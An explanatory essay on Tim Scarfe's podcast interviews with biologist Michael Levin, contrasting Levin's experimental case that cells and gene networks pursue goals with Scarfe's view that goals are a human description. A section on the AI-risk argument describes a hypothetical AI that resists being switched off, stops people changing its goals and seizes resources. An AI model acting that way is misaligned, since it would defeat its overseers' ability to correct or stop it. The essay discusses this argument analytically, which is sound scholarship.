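# Tim Scarfe's Interviews with Michael Levin on Intelligence Beyond Brains

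## The two interviews and the question behind them

Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University. He studies how cells build and repair a body, and he holds that cells, tissues and even simple networks of genes pursue goals. Tim Scarfe runs Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast and video channel about AI, and has interviewed Levin twice, in episodes from February 2023 and October 2024. Scarfe's view is nearly the opposite of Levin's. He has argued that goals are only a human way of describing behaviour, and that arguments that AI threatens human survival rely on them too heavily. The old question behind both interviews is whether something that behaves as if it wants an outcome actually wants it, or whether the wanting is only part of how we describe it.

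### The host and the guest

Scarfe holds a doctorate and presents Machine Learning Street Talk as a programme of long, technical conversations on AI, cognitive science, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, "with the hype surgically removed". Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, appears regularly. An older description from the show lists Duggar as joint head and the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher as a frequent guest.

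Machine Learning Street Talk often covers AI risk. Eighteen days after the 2024 Levin episode, it released a debate of more than four hours on the subject between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, and the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. In January 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discussed "designing out agency" to make AI safe, and in July 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research discussed how to look for hidden goals in AI models. The last two topics presuppose that an AI can have agency or goals in some sense that matters.

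According to the biography accompanying his *Collective Intelligence of the Agential Material of Life*, Levin has bachelor's degrees in computer science and biology, a Harvard doctorate on how embryos tell left from right, and more than 430 peer-reviewed publications. He directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts. Much of his laboratory's work concerns bioelectricity, here meaning the voltages that ordinary body cells, not only nerve cells, maintain across their membranes and use to coordinate growth.

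Levin had already spoken to AI audiences when Scarfe first interviewed him. Levin Lab's *Presentations* lists his December 2018 talk, "What Bodies Think About", at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### Four terms

*Agency* is a system's capacity to act towards its own goals. Someone crossing the kitchen for a glass of water has it, unlike a leaf blown across the yard. Most of the disagreement is about cases between these two. Levin treats agency as a matter of degree that experiments can measure, while Scarfe sees it as at least partly something observers ascribe.

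*Goal-directedness* is narrower and easier to observe. It is the tendency of a system to reach the same end state by different routes when something disturbs it. A commuter shows it by taking the bus to the office when the station is shut. William James gave the classic contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet and Romeo moves towards Juliet, and the two motions look alike when nothing is in the way. But if a card blocks the filings, they stay pressed against it forever, whereas Romeo looks for a way over a wall that blocks him.

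The definition still leaves awkward cases. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side, so it reaches one end state by many routes, yet few people would say it has a goal. One response is to ask how many kinds of obstacle a system can get around, and how different they are. The marble can return to the bottom after a push, but it can't overcome any other kind of obstacle. This test makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, which fits Levin's view, but it doesn't by itself show that anything inside the system represents the goal.

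*Diverse intelligence* is the study of problem-solving in any material or body, including cells, tissues, machines and collectives. For example, an ant colony in a kitchen settles on a short path to the sugar although no single ant has surveyed the room. A researcher in this field asks what problem the colony solves and how well, and leaves aside whether it has anything like a brain.

*Basal cognition* means simple forms of sensing, memory and decision in living things without brains. For example, one touch on a Venus flytrap's trigger hairs doesn't shut the trap, but a second touch within about twenty seconds does. The plant must therefore keep some trace of the first touch for that long. Whether this counts as cognition is open to argument, but it is memory in the plain sense of a stored state that changes later behaviour.

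Beyond claiming that such abilities are widespread, Levin holds that cognition came before life and that life arose as a way of scaling it up. When Thought Economics asked him about this view in a July 2026 interview, he traced it to an attempt to dissolve an assumption that he thinks pervades modern science. The view is much more contested than the modest claim about flytraps, and a reader can accept basal cognition without it.

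### Why goals matter to the argument about AI risk

The best-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic rests on two claims about goals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, so you can infer almost nothing about a system's final goals from how intelligent it is. He says "almost" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on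 them. But Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, and a mind that is intelligent in this sense could know every moral truth without being motivated to act on them.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot do this if someone has switched it off, so the task gives it a reason to stay on, even without a fear of death.

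Together the two claims lead from a capable AI to danger:

1. Developers build an AI that plans and acts in the world better than people do, and that steers towards some goal over long stretches of time.
2. By the orthogonality thesis, its competence is no assurance that the goal is a good one. Developers who fail to instil exactly the goal they intended may get a highly competent system that aims at something else.
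3. By instrumental convergence, nearly any such goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, stops people from changing the goal, and gathers money, computing power or materials.
4. People can switch the system off, and they need many of the same resources. The system then has a reason to get them out of the way and, being the better planner, perhaps the means.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so showing that bad goals are likely takes separate evidence about what training does to AI systems. The instrumental convergence argument applies only to systems whose goals extend over the physical world and well into the future. A chess program plays far better than any human and has the objective of winning, but it does nothing to protect its power supply because it plans only moves on a board. Levin calls the largest span of space and time that a system's goals cover its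 "cognitive light cone", and a chess program's would be tiny.

Scarfe's doubt is strongest at step 1, which assumes that there will be a goal stable enough to govern behaviour in untested circumstances. If "goal" is only a convenient summary of what a system has done so far, it is fair to ask why the summary should hold in new conditions, as the later steps need it to. A defender of the argument can answer that the steps require only a description that keeps predicting behaviour. Levin's work is relevant because he claims to find goals, by experiment, in things that have no brain and that nobody designed to have goals.

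### The 2023 interview

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Emergence, Intelligence, Transhumanism* (2023), Scarfe interviewed Levin and Irina Rish, a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Her research includes continual learning, in which a model learns new skills without losing old ones, and AI methods that borrow from neuroscience. The episode runs 55 minutes and 17 seconds. The podcast feed dates it 11 February 2023, while Tufts University and Levin's own list give 10 February.

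The show notes contain the guests' biographies and a timed list of chapters. After a two-minute introduction, Scarfe, Levin and Rish spent eleven minutes on emergence, ten on scaling laws, twenty-one on intelligence and just under eleven on transhumanism. The notes do not include Scarfe's questions or the guests' answers, so they do not show where Levin and Rish differed. The views described below come from other occasions.

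Emergence occurs when a whole has properties that its parts do not. For example, a traffic jam can drift backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. Levin's biography in the notes includes a biological example, in which a single fertilised egg gives rise to a complex animal that behaves. In Theories of Everything's *Consciousness, Biology, Universal Mind, Emergence, Cancer Research* (2024), Levin told the host, Curt Jaimungal, that one of the biggest myths in biology is that the best explanations lie at the level of molecules.

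Machine learning has its own version of the topic, and it leads straight to scaling laws. These are regularities in how a model improves as its builders make it larger or train it on more data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of its size:

L(N) ≈ (N₀ / N)^0.076

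N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and N₀ is a constant. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by about 0.84, provided that data and computing power do not run short. The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some skills sometimes seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size, and by early 2023 many researchers were calling these skills emergent.

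Some of that suddenness came from the scoring. If a model must give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, that figure becomes 59%. Steady progress on digits can therefore look like a leap when only whole answers are scored. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this case later in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The same problem could affect measurements of agency, since the choice of test can create a threshold that the system does not have.

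The chapter on intelligence was by far the longest. According to the notes, Levin's laboratory studies the collective intelligence of cells as they "navigate" several kinds of space. A transcriptional space is the set of all possible patterns of gene activity, and an anatomical space is the set of all possible body shapes. A cell or tissue occupies one point in such a space and navigates by moving to another, much as an animal moves through a landscape. If it reaches the same region from many starting points and around many obstacles, it is goal-directed by the definition above, even if it doesn't move through ordinary space.

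Levin presented these ideas to AI researchers the same week, in a talk called *Beyond the Brain*. He gave it on 14 February 2023 at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Washington. The talk's chapters include gradient descent in biology and parallels with multi-agent reinforcement learning. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, by many small adjustments that each reduce its error. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A chapter near the end is titled "Questioning ubiquitous intelligence", so the talk also gave some time to the obvious objection to his view.

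Transhumanism, the subject of the last chapter, is the view that people should use technology to push human abilities past their biological limits. Scarfe had already discussed it with Rish alone in Machine Learning Street Talk's *AGI, Complex Systems, Transhumanism*. They talked about how AI might help people flourish, and Rish suggested an alternative to treating AI as something to control. In the four-step argument, by contrast, control is the whole problem.

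### The 2024 interview and the record since

Levin was the only guest in the second interview, "Why Intelligence Isn't Limited to Brains". The episode appeared in the podcast feed on 24 October 2024 and lasts about 64 minutes. Levin Lab dates it 9 September, which could be when it was recorded or when it was first released elsewhere, but neither listing includes an explanation for the difference.

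No third interview appears in the Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) feed up to 2 November 2026 or in Levin's own list of interviews, which runs to 10 March 2026. The programme has cited Levin since the second interview, listing his 2022 paper *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* among the references for an episode from 2025 or later. That citation is not evidence that Levin has changed Scarfe's mind.

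The MLST conversations are a small part of what Levin has said in public. He lists nearly forty interviews for 2024 alone. The 2024 episode is the more useful of the two for comparing his views with Scarfe's, because Levin was the only guest and spent the hour arguing that cells and tissues pursue goals.

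## Levin's case that cells and tissues pursue goals

Levin told Scarfe that even a network of genes can learn, remember and solve problems, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes for *Why Intelligence Isn't Limited To Brains* (2024). He also discussed the cognitive light cone. Levin's papers give the definitions, data and method behind both ideas.

### Finding the model that works best

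In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) argues that experiment, rather than philosophy, has to determine how much agency a system has. An experimenter tries different ways of predicting and changing the system's behaviour to see which gives the most control for the least effort and knowledge. If the most efficient approach is to treat the system as having goals, then for Levin it has goals to that degree. He presents this as a variant of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Levin's version puts more weight on control.

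Levin arranges systems along an "axis of persuadability". A mechanical clock is at the low end, because you can change what it does only by altering its parts, which requires knowing how they work. A thermostat is a little higher. Someone who wants a warmer house can turn the dial from 18 to 21 degrees without knowing whether the heat comes from gas or electricity, because the thermostat keeps correcting until the room reaches 21. But the dial is the only way to adjust an ordinary thermostat without altering its parts, since rewards and punishments have no effect on it.

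They do work on a dog. The trainer supplies the biscuits, the dog's brain makes the necessary internal changes, and the trainer doesn't need to know what they are. Levin illustrates how much effort this saves with a pigeon that learned to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. To get the same result neuron by neuron, an experimenter would have to read the bird's visual signals, classify the videos, and then drive other neurons to make it walk to a button and peck. Levin doubts that anyone alive today will see that done. Humans are at the top of the axis, and an argument can radically change their behaviour.

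A cell belongs somewhere between the thermostat and the dog. Like the thermostat, it corrects departures from a preferred state, but for many quantities at once. Levin thinks cells can also find new ways to reach the same goal, whereas a thermostat just keeps signalling for heat if the boiler breaks. His best example is a planarian flatworm placed in barium, which blocks the channels through which potassium crosses cell membranes. The worm's head bursts, and it then grows a new one that barium doesn't harm. Researchers found that this adaptation involved changes in the activity of relatively few genes. Planarians don't encounter barium in the wild, so evolution is unlikely to have supplied a ready-made response, and their cells turn over too slowly for a few that happened to be resistant to have taken over.

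Levin interprets the result as a search through an enormous space of possible gene settings. He also offers a less dramatic explanation: barium may over-excite cells much as some familiar stresses do, so the cells reuse a response they already have. That would still be a form of generalisation, but it would need far less searching. Neither explanation establishes whether a cell responds to training as a dog does, which a higher place on the axis would require.

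The method can also count against agency. Levin doesn't say that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because a theory of thermos cognition would predict nothing that basic thermodynamics doesn't. But you can't predict where a mouse at the top of a hill will go next from Newton's laws alone, and a model of the mouse's goals will do better.

### How to draw a cognitive light cone

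Persuadability concerns how to influence a system. Levin uses the term "light cone" for the size of a system's goals. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) defines it by the most distant events, in space and time, that the system can measure and tries to regulate. He borrows the name from relativity, where a light cone separates the events that can influence a given event, or be influenced by it, from all others.

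The cone is an outline on a diagram with the system at the centre. The vertical axis is time, with the past below and the future above. The horizontal axis is distance, with the three dimensions of space reduced to one. The outline shows how far back the system's memory goes, how far ahead it can anticipate, and how far away the conditions it acts to change are. In practice, it can have almost any shape.

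Levin says only that microbes have minimal memory and do things like follow local gradients. Research on the gut bacterium *E. coli* allows a rough estimate of its cone's size. As it swims, the bacterium in effect compares the concentration of food over about the last second with that over the three seconds before, and it tends to keep going if the concentration is rising. At around 25 micrometres per second, it covers a tenth of a millimetre in those four seconds. So its cone is a few seconds tall and perhaps a tenth of a millimetre wide.

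A dog's cone extends far into the past, because dogs remember a lot, but only a little way into the future. Levin thinks you can't get a dog to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. Human memories last about a hundred years, and people plan decades ahead and sometimes try to change conditions across the whole planet. A century is about 800 million times as long as the bacterium's four seconds.

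The 2019 definition covered both what a system could measure and what it tried to regulate. In 2022 Levin separated the two and said that distances on the diagram represent the size of goals, not the range of the senses. For example, a person can see the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, without having any goal involving it. A forester who plants oaks for a harvest in 2150 has a goal that extends well past what they will live to see.

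Levin calls the scheme semi-quantitative, and the hard part is deciding which goals to plot. A young squirrel that has never lived through a winter still buries nuts in autumn. Its cone extends months into the future if its goal is to have food in January, but only a few minutes if its goal is just to bury the nut, in which case evolution accounts for the link to January. The 2022 paper describes the boundary as enclosing states a system can "represent or work to change", which allows either reading. A light cone drawn without further tests is an informed estimate, but an experimenter could help decide between the readings by emptying the squirrel's stores and seeing what it does about the loss.

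### Conditioning a network of genes

A gene regulatory network is a set of genes whose products switch one another on and off. Biologists usually treat it as a mechanism that can be changed only by altering its parts, for instance by adding a gene or editing the DNA that controls one. Following Levin's method, a researcher would try to train it instead. He told Theories of Everything in 2024 that such a network can have six kinds of learning, including the kind Pavlov found in dogs, which came to salivate at a bell after repeatedly hearing it when they were fed.

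*Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (2022) describes the test in detail. The experimenters choose three genes in a computer model. The first stands for the food, and stimulating it changes the activity of the second, the response gene. The third stands for the bell and at first does not affect the response gene. The experimenters stimulate the food and bell genes together, then the bell gene alone. If the response gene now reacts, the network has formed an association.

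It can do so without any change in its wiring. Take a toy network with a food gene F, a bell gene B, a response gene R and a fourth gene M that stays on once it has come on. At each step two rules fix what happens next:

- R comes on if F is on, or if B and M are both on.
- M comes on if F and B are both on, and stays on from then.

M is off at first. Stimulating B alone does nothing to R, and stimulating F alone turns R on but leaves M off. Stimulating F and B together turns M on permanently. After that, stimulating B alone turns R on, so the network has passed Pavlov's test. The only lasting change is that one gene, M, is now on.

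The real models are less tidy, and nobody knows in advance which genes could play which part, so the experimenters tried every assignment. A network of N genes has N(N−1)(N−2) assignments, or 6 for three genes and 720 for ten. They tested 35 models of real biological networks and 500 random networks, and also looked for habituation and sensitisation, in which a response weakens or strengthens with repetition. The random networks were needed for comparison because a ten-gene network, with 720 chances to pass, might well do so by luck. They did not show comparable memory, which suggests that the ability is more than a by-product of having many genes that affect one another.

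The toy network is far more limited than a dog in what it can learn, because M serves only one pair of genes and a second association would need another gene like it. *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks* (2012) found the same limitation in simulated chemical networks, where the genes specify in advance which two stimuli can become linked. A brain has the machinery for strengthening a connection at every synapse, so a dog can learn about bells, whistles or the sound of a particular car. Gene networks may be more flexible than those chemical networks, but passing Pavlov's test with one well-chosen trio of genes doesn't show that they are.

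Evidence from living cells is thinner. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013) also presents only a model. It sets out how conditioning might work in a bacterium, with a stress such as heat or a toxic chemical in the role of the food and the resulting change in protein levels as the response. In an experiment, researchers gave the single-celled *Paramecium caudatum* electric shocks along with a vibration, until the vibration alone made it take avoiding action. The effect lasted for the rest of the cell's life. But as *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (2008) points out, the experiment didn't rule out that the shocks had made the cell more reactive in general. A control group that got the same shocks and vibrations at unrelated times would have helped to distinguish this from learning.

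The more recent work has also used models. Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin, in *Associative Conditioning in Gene Regulatory Network Models Increases Integrative Causal Emergence* (2025), trained networks in this way and found that training increased how much each network acted as a whole, with effects that its genes did not have separately. This bears on Levin's larger claim that learning helps turn a collection of parts into a single agent, but it does not show whether living genes behave like the simulated ones.

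Levin's interest is partly medical. Patients often stop responding to a drug. If real gene networks can habituate and form associations, doctors might keep a drug effective by changing the timing of its doses, or train a patient's cells to respond to a harmless substance as they do to a harsh one. Such a treatment would be much better evidence than any simulation, because it would show that viewing cells as learners gives control that other approaches don't.

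### Cancer as a shrinking light cone

A single cell has small goals. Levin told Thought Economics that they concern such things as its metabolism and acidity. In a body, the same kind of cell helps build and maintain an organ, and Levin credits this growth in the scale of its goals largely to electrical communication. Cells pass electrical signals to their neighbours through small channels called gap junctions. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, calls the resulting networks "cognitive glue".

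Levin attributes cancer to a breakdown in the signals that bind cells together. He argues that a cell cut off from its neighbours' signals can no longer take part in the organ's goals and falls back on those of its single-celled ancestors, which were to multiply and to move wherever conditions are good. On his account, its cognitive light cone shrinks in space from an organ or a whole body to the surface of one cell, and in time from the decades over which healthy tissue maintains itself to perhaps a year, after which the tumour may have killed its host and itself. Levin stresses that the cancer cell is no more selfish than before, but that the self it looks after is smaller.

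If this is right, disturbing electrical communication should be able to cause cancerous behaviour in cells with normal DNA, and restoring it should be able to suppress tumours in cells whose genes promote them. Levin and his colleagues have tested both predictions in frogs.

In one set of experiments, the researchers depolarised a particular group of cells in genetically normal tadpoles, reducing the voltage across the cells' membranes. Pigment cells elsewhere in the animal then began to behave like a spreading melanoma. Chance determined which tadpoles were affected, but within each animal either all the pigment cells converted or none did, which Levin takes as a sign that they act as a unit. In the reverse experiments, the researchers gave frog embryos human cancer genes that normally produce tumours, and hyperpolarised cells, raising their membrane voltage, with either permanently active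 ion channels or proteins that could be switched on with light. Brook Chernet and Levin reported in 2013 that extra hyperpolarising channels significantly reduced, but did not eliminate, the formation of tumour-like growths.

These results are strong evidence that voltage is a cause of cancer-like behaviour and not just a symptom, because changing it was enough to set off the behaviour in one case and hold it back in another. They are weaker evidence about goals, because nobody measured the reach of any cell's goals before or after. Chernet and Levin also traced part of the effect to ordinary chemistry. Voltage affects how much butyrate, a small molecule that slows cell division, a cell takes in. A biologist could give that explanation without mentioning a self. Levin describes the 2013 experiments as confirming a prediction of his view, but they came six years before the light-cone paper,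 so the idea of the cone cannot have led to them.

The cone might help researchers choose their next experiments, which could prove it wrong. If it is right, doctors should sometimes be able to treat a tumour by reconnecting its cells to the surrounding tissue instead of killing them, and the degree of reconnection should predict success better than the damage to each cell's DNA.

### Levels that solve problems for one another

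In Levin's view, the body has competent parts at every level. Molecular networks keep a cell's chemistry in order, cells build tissues, tissues build organs, and each level handles problems so that the level above doesn't have to. He calls this multi-scale competency.

In a normal animal, about ten cells join to form the ring of a kidney tubule's wall. When experimenters make the cells much larger than usual, a single cell bends around on itself to form a tube of the same diameter. The first method depends on communication between cells, and the second on the internal skeleton of one cell. In Levin's terms, the organ has the goal of forming a tube of a certain width, and the lower levels supply whatever means are available.

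Levin says that the higher level also influences the lower one by reshaping its options, so that the parts can do what is locally easiest and still serve a larger end. His everyday example is someone who locks the fridge at night and hides the key. When they get hungry at midnight, they are no wiser than before, but going back to bed is now less trouble than eating. He suggests that stress signals may have a similar effect in an embryo. A misplaced organ causes stress in the cells around it, and those cells reduce their own stress by getting out of the way, without any information about where the organ belongs.

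This answers the objection that if you look closely enough at a cell, you find only chemistry. Levin agrees that you do, but he thinks the same is true of a brain, because a larger goal-directed system is made of parts that follow their local gradients.

*There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Levin's 2023 paper with the roboticist Joshua Bongard, develops a related idea called polycomputing, in which one physical process can compute different things for different observers. Suppose an electronic gate's output is high only when both inputs are high. An engineer who reads "high" as 1 has an AND gate. Another who reads "low" as 1 has an OR gate with the same voltages, because the output is low whenever at least one input is low. In a body, the voltage across a cell's membrane affects what that cell takes in, while its neighbours may respond to the same voltage as a signal about growth.

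The Lifeboat Foundation's outline of a talk by Levin describes polycomputing as "observer-dependent", which complicates his case that cells and tissues pursue goals. If there is no single answer to what a process computes, there may be no single answer to what goal it serves either.

### Does this make agency too cheap?

If a thermostat has a goal, it is hard to say what doesn't, and the word becomes uninformative. Levin invites this objection by writing that a minimal goal-directedness "permeates all of physics". Engineers can add that they already have words for what he describes. A thermostat has a set point, a sensor and a way to correct errors, and calling the set point a goal doesn't make the device more capable.

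Levin largely accepts the engineers' description. In 2019 he wrote that he means "goal" in the sense of control theory, and in 2022 he called simple feedback circuits a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He argues that human goals must have evolved from something simpler, and that feedback is the simplest version. He also asks critics to say where real preferences begin. Engineers could in principle build a robot with 5% human brain cells, a person with 5% machinery, and everything in between, and no percentage seems to mark the point where true wanting starts.

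That argument shows that a sharp line is implausible, but not that the simplest systems have a little agency. A village can lose its inhabitants one at a time until none are left, with no clear moment at which it stops being a village.

Levin has a better reply in his method, which accepts a claim of agency only if it helps predict or control the system. The thermos fails because talk of its goals improves no prediction. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) similarly defends goal-directedness by whether experiments can test it and whether it leads to the discovery of new capabilities, and contrasts this with explaining results after the fact. The pigeon passes easily, since training it works and controlling its neurons does not. The thermostat barely passes, because saying "it is trying to reach 21 degrees" does little more than spare its owner from learning some of the wiring. Gene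 networks pass in simulation. The cancer work has given experimenters a new means of control, voltage, but it isn't clear how much the talk of goals contributed to finding it.

So the objection that goals are too easy to attribute mostly fails against the method, although it does apply to the remark about all of physics. Another problem is that the most efficient model depends on what the person using it knows and can calculate. Someone with a complete account of a flatworm's chemistry, and a computer fast enough to run it, might not need to consider the worm's goals. Levin accepts this, and says that an estimate of a system's intelligence reflects the observer as much as the system.

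Some of what he reports doesn't depend on the observer in that way. When experimenters put a tadpole's eyes and jaws in the wrong places, the organs move along unusual routes and stop once they have formed a largely normal frog face. Anyone can count the kinds of disturbance a tissue overcomes, whatever they think about goals, so this is good evidence that tissues are goal-directed in the behavioural sense. It doesn't show whether the tissue also wants the face, and the 2019 paper barely discusses experience.

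## Scarfe's case that goals are a human way of describing things

Levin considers a goal real to the degree that attributing it to a system helps someone predict or control that system. Scarfe agrees that describing systems this way is useful, but thinks its usefulness is mostly evidence about the people who do it. He made this case in "Agentialism and the Free Energy Principle", an essay for the Substack newsletter of his programme, *Machine Learning Street Talk*.

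Scarfe wrote the essay around the turn of 2023 to 2024, and in it he comments on a recent public appeal to OpenAI by the AI company VERSES. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. In December 2023, VERSES asked it to keep that promise. Scarfe called the appeal "at best a cynical PR stunt and at worst AGI grifting". He pointed out that OpenAI used "AGI" to mean a machine that outperforms people at economically valuable work, while VERSES meant something more like an ecosystem of people and devices.

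### The argument in five steps

1. Language models have no agency of their own. The people who use them supply the purpose.
2. Single agents don't really plan. What looks like planning is computation spread over a whole system of agents, their surroundings and the information they share.
3. Goals are a basic category of human thought, which people project onto other things. They are an "anthropomorphic instrumental fiction".
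4. Whatever does correspond to goals in an animal or machine arises together with its intelligence, from the same physical dynamics. The two are "likely to be entangled in an extremely complex fashion".
5. Arguments for existential risk that treat intelligence and goals as separable, as the orthogonality thesis does, therefore fail.

The third step is a form of instrumentalism about goals, the view that ascribing a goal to something is a way of predicting its behaviour, not a report of an inner fact. In the LinkedIn post introducing the essay, Scarfe asked why, if goals are only a fiction of this kind, so many researchers think that modelling them explicitly would lead to AGI. He defends the view himself in the essay, and he took the same side in a discussion with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy.

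Scarfe bases the first step of his argument on how people used chatbots in 2023. The user decides what to ask, which answers to keep and what to use them for, and experts get more from the model than beginners because they spot its mistakes. Scarfe compares this to exploring the Mandelbrot set, a fractal with endless detail, where the person at the screen chooses where to zoom in. But the user's role depended partly on how people ran the models. A developer can write a short program that feeds each answer back in as the next prompt, so that nobody has to choose every step.

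### Crabs, and planning without a planner

Scarfe illustrates the second step with crabs. Several groups of crustaceans with longer bodies have separately evolved a crab's wide, flat shell and tucked-under tail, a process biologists call carcinisation. King crabs, for instance, probably descend from hermit crabs. This happened because slightly more crab-like animals did slightly better in each generation. No engineer had the shape in mind, though the repeated result makes it look as if one did. Scarfe suspects that human planning is more like this process than it feels.

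The crabs show that a process can look planned when nobody planned it, which is a good reason to be careful about calling something planned, but they don't show that nobody plans. Someone who books a flight in March for a wedding in July does so because they are thinking about July, whereas nothing in the hermit crab lineage represented the king crab that would evolve from it. Scarfe can answer that the calendar, the invitation and the airline's timetable explain much of the booking, which is true, but the traveller's own planning still explains some of it.

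### What Scarfe takes from the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is a way to describe purposeful behaviour without a separate term for purpose. On this account, anything that persists behaves as if it predicts its surroundings and minimises surprise. The surprise of sensing something is defined as −ln p, where p is the probability that a system of that kind would sense it.

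Suppose a living body's temperature has a 0.98 probability of being near 37°C and a 0.001 probability of being near 40°C. The surprise is about 0.02 at 37°C and 6.9 at 40°C. A body that starts to overheat sweats, which brings the surprise back down. An observer would say that the body wants to be at 37°C, but in Friston's mathematics this goal is already part of the prediction.

A system usually can't work out its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can work with a substitute, the free energy:

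F = −ln p(o) + D

Here o is what the system senses, and D measures how far its current guess about the causes of o is from the best possible guess. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. The system can lower F by improving its guess, as in perception, or by acting so that it senses something more expected.

Scarfe draws on a short statement of the principle by Maxwell Ramstead, who applies it to everything from rocks to people. Ramstead also treats the representations that scientists attribute to brains as useful constructs for explanation, and Scarfe treats goals the same way. Both consider the "as if" important. The notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *DOES AI HAVE AGENCY?* (7 January 2024), an episode with Friston and his colleague Riddhi Pitliya, include a similar qualification, connecting agency with organisms that "appear to plan ahead".

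If the principle also applies to a rock, something else has to distinguish a rock from a rabbit. Scarfe uses "agential density", which is high when a system has many ways of acting to keep itself going. He allows that markets, languages and cultures can have it, although they have no physical boundary. So he grades agency much as Levin does, but denies that the grades measure anything like wanting. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck*, Beck similarly describes an agent as "a really sophisticated object" that differs from other objects only by degree. That is Beck's opinion, and Scarfe's reply of "Yeah" may only be meant to keep him talking.

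Scarfe also noticed a problem for anyone who wants to do without goals. Friston's theory is supposed to need no explicit planning, but programs based on it usually compare possible courses of action and pick the one with the best expected result. Scarfe thinks programmers do this to keep the calculation manageable, and worries that it makes the programs brittle. He may be right, but if programmers have to add explicit goals to the theory to get a working program, goals are probably more than a way of describing things.

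### Does the conclusion follow?

Scarfe supports the claim that goals are a human category by citing the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who with Katherine Kinzler lists recognizing goal-directed action among the basic capacities of human infants. In Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments, for example, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then the toys were swapped. The infants looked longer, which usually indicates surprise, when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy. They had apparently been tracking the goal of the reach.

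This is good evidence that people are quick to see goals, and it should make anyone suspicious of seeing them in a chatbot. But it isn't evidence that goals are an anthropomorphic fiction. Spelke's research also shows that young infants expect solid objects to go on existing when out of sight, which is no reason to think solid objects are fictional.

Something we call a fiction can still do harm. Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. No atom in a lorry is its centre of gravity, yet a lorry whose centre of gravity is too high will tip over on a bend. Similarly, a company deciding whether to give an AI system access to its bank account needs to know what the system will do there, whether or not the system really wants anything. Dennett also held that the patterns we describe as beliefs and desires are real, so his view supports Scarfe's case less than it first appears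 to.

The third and fourth steps are hard to reconcile. If goals exist only in our descriptions, the machine contains no goals for its intelligence to be entangled with. Scarfe's best reply would be that the same physical dynamics produce both the behaviour we call intelligent and the behaviour we call goal-directed, so nobody can change one without changing the other.

Engineers can test that, and simple systems are evidence against it. If you reverse the reward in a chess program that learns by playing itself, the same training method will produce a program that is expert at getting checkmated. Scarfe could reply that chess is too narrow, and that people gave the program its goal. He thinks general intelligence would need physical processes or very high-resolution simulations of them, which is also why he thinks a dangerous machine is a long way off.

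Human goals and abilities may well be entangled in the way he describes. Someone who learns the violin usually comes to want different things from music. But entanglement isn't reassuring in itself, because if developers can't adjust a system's goals without disturbing everything else about it, they will find it harder to give the system the goals they intend.

### Can a search with a set goal find anything new?

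Another of Scarfe's reasons for distrusting goals comes from the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, who argues that a fixed objective is a poor guide to ambitious discoveries because the steps that lead to them often look nothing like the end result. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site.

Stanley's main evidence is Picbreeder, a website on which visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing which of several variants should have "offspring". One line of images ended in a skull, although nobody had set out to make one. An earlier visitor had liked a symmetrical shape, and later images kept the symmetry. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026), Budd, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, and Scarfe report that Stanley and his colleagues could open the skull's mouth or make an eye wink by changing single numbers in the small neural network that drew it. When the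 researchers trained a similar network directly to copy the skull, its picture was almost identical, but its internal structure was tangled. Budd and Scarfe concede that the comparison wasn't quite fair, since a network that has to produce only one picture can memorise it.

In the Substack essay, Scarfe had claimed much more than Stanley's evidence showed. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had suggested that adding a goal-directed search to a language model might produce new knowledge. Scarfe rejected this idea, and on LinkedIn he called it "preposterous". He argued that such a search only recombines what is already in a small space that people defined beforehand, whereas new knowledge is "paradigmatically new".

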